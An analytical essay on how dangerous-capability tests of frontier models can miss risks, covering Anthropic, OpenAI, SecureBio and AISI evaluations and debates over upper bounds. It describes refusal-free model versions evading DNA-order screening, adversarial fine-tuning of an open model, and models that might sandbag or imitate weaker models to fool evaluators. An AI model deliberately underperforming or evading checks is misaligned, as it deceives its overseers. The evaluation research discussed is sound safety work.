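Anthropic's finding depends mostly on experts who worked with the model and concluded that it lacked strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and a sound sense of how reliable its technical advice was. There may have been fewer than ten experts, and only three assessed help with chemical weapons. Suppose, for illustration, that one expert in five could get dangerous help from a model. The chance that all three experts would fail to get it is $0.8^3$, or 51%, so the exercise would miss the danger about half the time. With ten experts, the chance would be 11%.

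The reviewers also questioned an automated test that gave the model a graphics processor, two hours of tool time and a million tokens to design RNA sequences. At the price of a similar Anthropic model, a million tokens cost $50, which would pay a research scientist for 12 to 20 minutes at the wages the reviewers assumed. The people who took the test for comparison had two to three hours.

It is uncertain whether a larger budget would have helped. In AISI's experiments, extra tokens raised scores in hacking and mathematics but made little difference to medical answers. Scores on the RNA test were below the maximum, however, so they could have risen. Anthropic could settle this by running the test at several budgets and publishing the scores.

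Anthropic had given outsiders a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 to test for other risks, such as those from models acting on their own. It disclosed no such outside testing for chemical and biological weapons, where its finding depends most on private judgement. The reviewers proposed that an outsider see the unpublished data, question Anthropic and state publicly whether the evidence supports the finding.

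In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) points out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can already request an outside review of the company's risk reports but had not done so for the August one. That report does include a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, which has some value because Claude raised at least one of the same concerns as thezvi. But thezvi also complains that Anthropic several times concedes an objection in the report without changing its conclusion, which an outside reviewer could have challenged before publication.

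### SecureBio's tests of OpenAI's models

SecureBio runs its own biology tests on models before their release, so its reviews can include findings that readers couldn't get from a system card. Its results depend on which version of the model the developer provides.

In April 2026 SecureBio had a week to test near-final versions of GPT-5.5. The model scored 52% on the Virology Capabilities Test, beating every expert. In a longer exercise on designing proteins, it refused so often that SecureBio found it difficult to draw conclusions from the remaining attempts. Three biologists questioned it for about 22 hours but couldn't find the limits of its knowledge in some areas of virology because it refused to answer, though some of its refusals contained part of the answer.

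SecureBio often leaves refusals out of the score. This measures ability better than counting each refusal as a failure, but it can mislead, much as METR's time horizon did when METR left out the runs with cheating. For example, Claude Opus 4 scored higher than GPT-5.5 on a test about dangerous human pathogens, but its score counted only the questions it agreed to answer, which were less than 10% of the test and may have been the easy ones.

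OpenAI also supplied a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without trained refusals. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, this version set a new record at evading the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders, though its method would be inconvenient in practice. The version intended for release refused the task, so a test of that version alone would have recorded no success without showing whether the model had the ability.

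SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), published in December, covers the model that OpenAI had rated High in biology. SecureBio got access on 26 October, sent preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the model's release. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the virology test, compared with 21.6% for the experts. It did slightly better than GPT-6 Astra on some tests and worse on others, and SecureBio saw no "distinct step change".

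This independently supports OpenAI's finding that the model has strong biological abilities, but it is much weaker support for placing the model below the next level, Critical. A small difference from GPT-6 Astra supports that placement only if someone has shown that GPT-6 Astra was below Critical. Also, question sets on which models far outscore experts have little room left to show a further jump.

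SecureBio's most useful finding was about safeguards. With OpenAI's separate filters off, an early version of the model refused only 2.1% of requests for help evading DNA checks, while earlier models had refused them all. SecureBio found this in four days of testing and reported it to OpenAI, which supplied a new version that refused every request. Versions with the full safeguards had blocked the requests throughout, but SecureBio notes that attackers may get past filters and that developers switch them off for trusted customers.

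### One missing step

Another objection to the CB-2 findings is that thresholds like CB-2 favour the answer "not crossed", a problem that better testing would only partly solve. A model crosses CB-2 when it provides what someone needs to produce a new weapon. Evaluators need evidence about every stage of that work to conclude that a model has crossed the threshold, but one missing or doubtful stage is enough to conclude that it hasn't. Some stage is always in doubt because nobody can ethically run the whole process as a test.

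A simple calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the work has $n$ steps, evaluators test each one separately, and they declare the threshold crossed only if the model passes every test. If a fully able model fails each test with probability $m$, independently of the others, the chance that evaluators wrongly clear it is

$$P(\text{not crossed}\mid\text{able})=1-(1-m)^n .$$

If each test has a 10% miss rate, evaluators would wrongly clear an able model 41% of the time with five steps and 65% of the time with ten. With the earlier prior of 30%, a model found "not crossed" after five tests would still have a 15% chance of being able, compared with 4% after a single test with the same miss rate. Adding steps doesn't raise the risk of false alarms in the same way, because a model that can't do one of the steps is wrongly found "crossed" only if it gets a false pass on the test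 for that step.

Anthropic could answer that a model can't complete the work if it can't do one of the required steps. That is correct, and the reviewers of Mythos 5.1 agreed with Anthropic's finding. But the answer holds only if the model truly can't do the step, rather than being untested or badly tested on it, and if nobody else can do the step instead. For example, a team with its own chemist may not need the model's help with chemistry.

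OpenAI's experience with Astra counts against applying the argument to every threshold that describes an end state. OpenAI's Critical threshold in cybersecurity describes one, yet OpenAI declared within a month that Astra had reached it. OpenAI could make that judgement because evaluators can safely carry out a full attack on a real browser on their own computer. The bias towards "not crossed" is therefore strongest where nobody can test the end state, as with new biological weapons.

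The harm from this bias also depends on what the developer does when the evidence is inconclusive. Anthropic, for example, added safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because of such doubt. A developer can keep a distant threshold and still avoid much of the harm if its policy is to treat a model not having been shown to be below that threshold as a reason to act.

### Earlier warnings and false alarms

The proposed remedy keeps thresholds such as CB-2 and adds warning levels below them. Each level is tied to one bottleneck and to something a developer can measure, such as how quickly novices finish a laboratory task with a model's help or how often an expert has to correct the model's plans. The developer would commit in advance to stronger protections if a model reached one of these levels.

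Using several warning levels makes false alarms more likely. Suppose there are five levels and a harmless model sets off each one 10% of the time, independently. At least one will go off for 41% of harmless models. If each level independently misses a dangerous model 10% of the time, all five will miss it only once in 100,000 cases. With a 30% prior probability that a model is dangerous, about half of all alarms would be false.

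Whether that is too many depends on what a developer does after an alarm. If it adds filters on biology questions, some people with harmless questions will be refused. After the release of GPT-5.6 Sol to selected customers, SecureBio found that it refused 66% of high-risk prompts and answered 99% of safe ones. If one biology question in 1,000 were high-risk, then out of 100,000 questions the safeguards would stop 66 dangerous ones and refuse 999 harmless ones, about 15 for each dangerous one stopped. For a model that could help to cause a pandemic, those harmless refusals are a small drawback. For a harmless model, the refusals would protect nobody, though a developer that can't tell whether its model is dangerous may still prefer to keep the filters. Delaying a release or halting training at every alarm would be much harder to justify if half of the alarms were false.

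Frequent false alarms may also lead developers to weaken their rules. thezvi expects that if a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, its developer will change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. He would accept some loosening on good evidence, since rules that can never become more lenient would have to be lax from the start. But he wants a much higher bar for changing a rule when a release is waiting on it.

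A score of 0.6 on Anthropic's research tasks was in effect a warning level. Opus 4.6 exceeded it, and METR's later judgement implies that the alarm was false. Anthropic responded by putting more weight on a survey of its own staff. If Anthropic had committed beforehand to a modest response, such as an outside review before release, a false alarm would have delayed the release by a few weeks. Anthropic would also have heard METR's objections to the survey while it was still deciding what to do.

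## Can testing ever establish an upper bound?

Outside reviewers can catch a badly run survey, but a developer that says its model is too weak to be dangerous still needs a limit on what the model could do in setups nobody tried. Barnett and Thiergart hold that behavioural tests cannot provide this limit, while researchers who write safety cases think a developer can argue for one. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because "upper bound" can mean different things.

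### Two kinds of ceiling

When a model fails a task, it is always possible that new prompts, tools or training would let it succeed. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model can pick up skills from the text it reads while working, so one that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task might learn the missing skills during use. They limit their claim to current methods, which judge ability from behaviour.

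Clymer and colleagues think an inability argument can be strong enough to show, on its own, that the risk of catastrophe is acceptably low, for example a 0.1% probability while the system is deployed. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers developers the template claim that a system cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used", and pairs it with evidence that the model refuses harmful requests. This pairing is odd, because anyone who can modify a model can train the refusals away.

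What any conceivable setup could get out of a model is a different matter from what a fraudster with $1,000 could. Let $B_E$ be the best success rate that the evaluators find, and $B_A$ the best that a given class of attackers will find while the model is in use. The harm depends on $B_A$, rather than on the true maximum $C_S$, which perhaps nobody will ever reach. If the model becomes dangerous at a success rate of $\tau$, the developer needs to show that

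$$P(B_A \ge \tau) < \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the probability of error it will accept. The evaluators know only $B_E$. If that is 10% and $\tau$ is 50%, the developer has to show that attackers are very unlikely to beat the evaluators' result by 40 points.

Barnett and Thiergart accept this kind of claim in principle for misuse, provided that evaluators are better than attackers at finding dangerous uses. Clymer et al. and Goemans et al. also judge evaluators' efforts against the relevant attackers' efforts. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU's Code of Practice for AI developers similarly requires elicitation to match the capabilities of potential misusers.

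For human misuse, then, the dispute is mostly about whether developers meet this condition and whether anyone can justify a value for $\delta$. Barnett and Thiergart think it "extremely likely" that current tests overlook important threats or fail to bring out abilities. They think evaluators can probably outdo amateurs, but perhaps not states, whose skills are secret. Goemans and colleagues also give no value for $\delta$, and use a qualitative risk threshold because they think test results cannot yet support a numerical one.

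Evaluators also have to outdo the best attacker rather than the typical one. If each of 1,000 attackers independently had a 0.1% chance of finding a technique the evaluators missed, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of them would find it. If that person posted it online, the other 999 could use it too.

### Training a model to be dangerous

Evaluators can gain an advantage over ordinary customers by testing a version of the model that doesn't refuse. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from an industry body, counts this as good practice because even attackers with few resources can get around refusals. Testing this version supports the effort premise, that the model tried to do the task, but it doesn't give the model better tools or new skills.

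In August 2025 OpenAI went further with gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how they trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a seven-figure computing budget, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

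The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and gave it questions from several collections, along with laboratory protocols into which OpenAI's o3 had inserted errors. For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag puzzles and blocked websites that contained solutions.

The training made a large difference on some biology tests. On long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version beat the expert baseline of 20%. The retrained version still did worse than experts at finding errors in protocols. It hardly improved at hacking. The released model had never refused those tasks, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. On the simulated networks, it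 scored zero unless it got hints.

The retrained model scored below o3 on nearly all of OpenAI's own tests and about the same as o3 on four tests from SecureBio. OpenAI had already judged that o3 was below its High threshold. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field, even after this training.

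This is far better evidence than a refusal rate. It supports the effort and elicitation premises, and part of the stability premise, because it anticipates how people might modify the model. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have reached the model's limit. Their training sets were small and contained no attacks on previously unknown flaws in real software. Their agent software was simple, and they didn't restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. An attacker could address any of these limitations after the release. The conclusion also relies on OpenAI's unexplained rating of o3, and more training wouldn't help if the evaluators chose the wrong proxy task or overlooked a threat.

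### Spending more until scores stop rising

If a model's score stops improving with extra compute, that supports the elicitation premise. AISI gave seven models larger token budgets on two simulated networks and saw no levelling off. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. This required no particular skill from the person running the model, so an attacker with enough money could get the same improvement.

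Scores on other tests do level off. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that a much larger token budget brought one model negligible gains on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. Its experiments used limits of 2.5 million and 5 million tokens. However, the model hit the limit on about 81% of the tasks it failed, so it might have solved some of them with a far larger budget, as models did on some of AISI's tasks. AISI also warns that more runs could shift the plateaus in its own curves.

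A plateau applies only to one way of using the budget. With gpt-oss, taking the most common of many answers didn't improve biology scores, but repeated attempts did help it solve hacking puzzles. Wallace and colleagues estimated that 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle would solve 75% of them at least once. They think needing so many attempts would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live system. It might not deter a well-funded attacker who searches public code for flaws and can fail in private.

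### Leaving a margin

Evaluators can give the model easier tasks and set the threshold well below the point of danger. This supports the stability premise and makes up for some under-elicitation. The Frontier Model Forum suggests leaving room for better techniques or treating results as valid for only a limited time. The EU Code requires a safety margin that accounts for gaps in the evaluations, according to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin.

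It is hard to know how large the margin should be. Naptime took GPT-4 Turbo's hacking score from nearly zero to the maximum, so no margin on that scale would have been enough. The length of the tasks is a more useful scale. In AISI's tests, a larger token budget alone made the time horizon of the best models about seven times as long. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a sevenfold increase is worth about 13 months of progress:

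$$4.7 \times \log_2 7 \approx 13.$$

A developer may therefore have no margin if it tests with the small budget and sets its threshold at tasks five times as long as those the model can complete.

A margin can also run out sooner than the developer expects as later models improve. Suppose the threshold is at tasks eight times as long as those the current model can do, which is three doublings away. At the rate AISI estimated in November 2025, eight months per doubling, models would reach the threshold in two years. At the rate it estimated three months later, they would reach it in 14 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

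Barnett and Thiergart's more basic objection is that models may not learn the easier tasks first. A single improvement in training or elicitation could produce both the easier ability and the dangerous one at the same time, without warning.

### Learning from earlier models and from use

The Frontier Model Forum describes a shortcut that avoids some of these difficulties. A developer can accept a new model if it is less capable than one already judged safe without safeguards, or if it is about as capable as a model made safe by safeguards and will have similar ones. Wide use of the earlier model supports the coverage premise, because its users may have revealed threats that evaluators hadn't thought of. EU rules make a similar allowance. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers might not have to publish summaries for a model that qualifies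 as "similarly safe or safer".

If a new model is judged to be below a danger threshold because it is similar to an earlier model, any mistake about the earlier model carries over. The new model must also be no better at any skill that matters for the harm, and an overall score can hide an improvement in one of those skills. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*, in July 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as below the thresholds that Mythos 5 had not reached, because the two models were similarly capable. Yet Opus 5 looked marginally better at virology.

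Wallace and colleagues warn that small improvements could add up to a dangerous level of capability across a series of open models, even if none is a clear step up from the last. If each were 5% more capable than the one before, capability would double in 15 releases.

Once a model is released, its users will try far more setups than any evaluator could. If nobody reports serious misuse, the developer can treat the lack of reports as a failed capability test, with a miss rate equal to the chance that misuse would go unnoticed. Suppose the probability that the model is dangerous was 30% before release. A period without reports lowers it to 4% if people would notice misuse 90% of the time, but only to about 26% if they would notice it 20% of the time. Safeguards may also explain a lack of reports.

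As with Opus 4.6, this evidence comes too late to inform the decision to release. Goemans and colleagues note that harm may also happen before a developer can react, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

### When attackers have the weights

Evaluators' special access to a model gives them much less of an advantage if its weights are public or stolen, because attackers can then also remove its refusals and train it further. Barnett and Thiergart write that this puts attackers on "essentially the same footing" as evaluators.

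That is a slight exaggeration for gpt-oss. OpenAI used its most effective training methods in the study, and few attackers could match them at the time of release. But attackers can keep trying for years and use techniques that didn't exist when the evaluators stopped testing. Because a developer can't withdraw an open model, Goemans and colleagues expect its safety case to anticipate more of these later attacks.

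If a developer keeps a model's weights private, an argument that relies on the evaluators' special access also depends on nobody stealing the weights. Barnett and Thiergart cite experts who believe that determined states could steal them.

### Models that act on their own

Evaluators can estimate how much money and skill a human attacker has, but these estimates don't help with a model that pursues its own goals, because it could use abilities that no person knows how to bring out. For example, Barnett and Thiergart describe a type of software flaw that only the model has discovered. Evaluators can't train the model to reveal this skill, because they have no examples of it. A model that pursues its own goals might also underperform on purpose, or cause harm inside the company developing it before the final tests.

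Mahran offers a formal argument that behaviour alone cannot establish a ceiling in this case. He describes every model and every evaluator by which inputs it can tell apart. A model that can make all the distinctions its evaluator can make, and knows how the evaluator sees things, can answer as though it made no finer ones. At the extreme, a strong model $M$ gives the same answer as a weaker model $W$ to every possible input $s$:

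$$\beta_M(s)=\beta_W(s)\quad\text{for all } s.$$

A strong model can imitate a weak one by giving the same answers, and anyone who sees only the answers must then reach the same verdict on both. A weak model can't imitate a strong one, because it has to give the same answer to any two inputs that it can't tell apart. Tests can therefore show that a model can tell two inputs apart, but evaluators have to assume that it is cooperating before they can conclude that it can't.

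The proof shows that perfect imitation would be undetectable, but it doesn't show that any real model could imitate perfectly. Mahran's theory doesn't cover whether the strong model could work out the weaker one's answers. In his terms, further training produces a different model, which might no longer imitate anything. In the auditing game, training on the task itself exposed the hidden abilities. Evaluators can also use evidence that the model doesn't control, for example by adding random noise to its weights and checking whether its performance improves. Tools that read a model's internal activity may help too, but they cannot prove that an ability is absent if they miss differences between the model's internal states.

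Google DeepMind published an inability argument of this kind for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. It argued that a model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances, to cause severe harm covertly, and that failed tests showed Gemini lacked them. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues report on about four person-months spent checking this argument. They found moderate support for the claim that the model does not reliably show these abilities in DeepMind's tests, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks them in deployment. Drawing on experience in other safety-critical industries, they concluded that behavioural tests alone could not give enough assurance for such a high-stakes decision.

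The reviewers also doubted that severe harm requires so much stealth. They cited a faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million computers in 2024, and a software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital over $460 million in 2012. Only the first meets the reviewers' definition of severe harm, which sets the financial threshold at $1 billion, and both were accidents rather than sabotage. Still, they show that a single bad change can do great damage if ordinary checks miss it. A model with the right access might therefore need less stealth than DeepMind assumed.

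### When models pass the easy tests

Inability arguments depend on models failing tests, and such failures are becoming harder to find. AISI reports that models could complete apprentice-level hacking tasks in 2023 and in 2025 began completing expert-level tasks, which typically require over ten years of experience. The argument Goemans and colleagues worked through depended on a model scoring no higher than apprentice level. Clymer and colleagues expected inability arguments to stop working as models improved, because a model that could automate half of all intellectual work would probably have some dangerous abilities.

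Passing an easy test doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, so a developer whose model starts to pass loses evidence of safety without gaining much evidence of danger. The developer can switch to harder tasks that the model still fails, but those failures are weaker evidence of safety, because a harder task is less likely to be necessary for causing the harm.

If a model overcomes every obstacle that experts have identified, the Frontier Model Forum suggests adding safeguards as a precaution or simulating large parts of an attack from start to finish. Such simulations are more realistic than tests of single skills, but running them for every model may not be feasible. The Forum also advises caution about negative results, because a slightly different scenario or a larger sample might reveal an ability.

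Some developers turn to judgement instead. thezvi complains that the tests of Opus 5's ability to work on its own were "fully saturated" and that Anthropic was "going on vibes". For Opus 4.6, Anthropic had relied on the staff survey that METR criticised. People who have used a model for weeks may know things about it that no test measures, but nobody knows how often their judgement misses a dangerous ability.

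Evaluators who rely on judgement can also mistake a correctable weakness for a limit. Anthropic considered Opus 5 weaker in biology partly because it wasted effort checking its own work and overcomplicated tasks. thezvi replies that no smart user would let the model sit idle for eight hours of a 24-hour, $10,000 study. The weakness limits attackers only if they couldn't correct it with better instructions.

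Developers can also switch from arguing that the model is unable to cause harm to arguing that safeguards will prevent it, as Clymer and colleagues expected. But they then have to show that neither users nor the model can get past the safeguards, which again requires an upper bound on what users and the model can do. This bound may be easier to defend, because a developer can watch for attempts and repair a filter after someone gets through. The safeguards argument also depends on keeping the weights secure, so the developer of an open model can't rely on it. For gpt-oss, OpenAI argued instead that the model was not capable enough to reach High and added little to what was already available. OpenAI reported that another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most biology tests.
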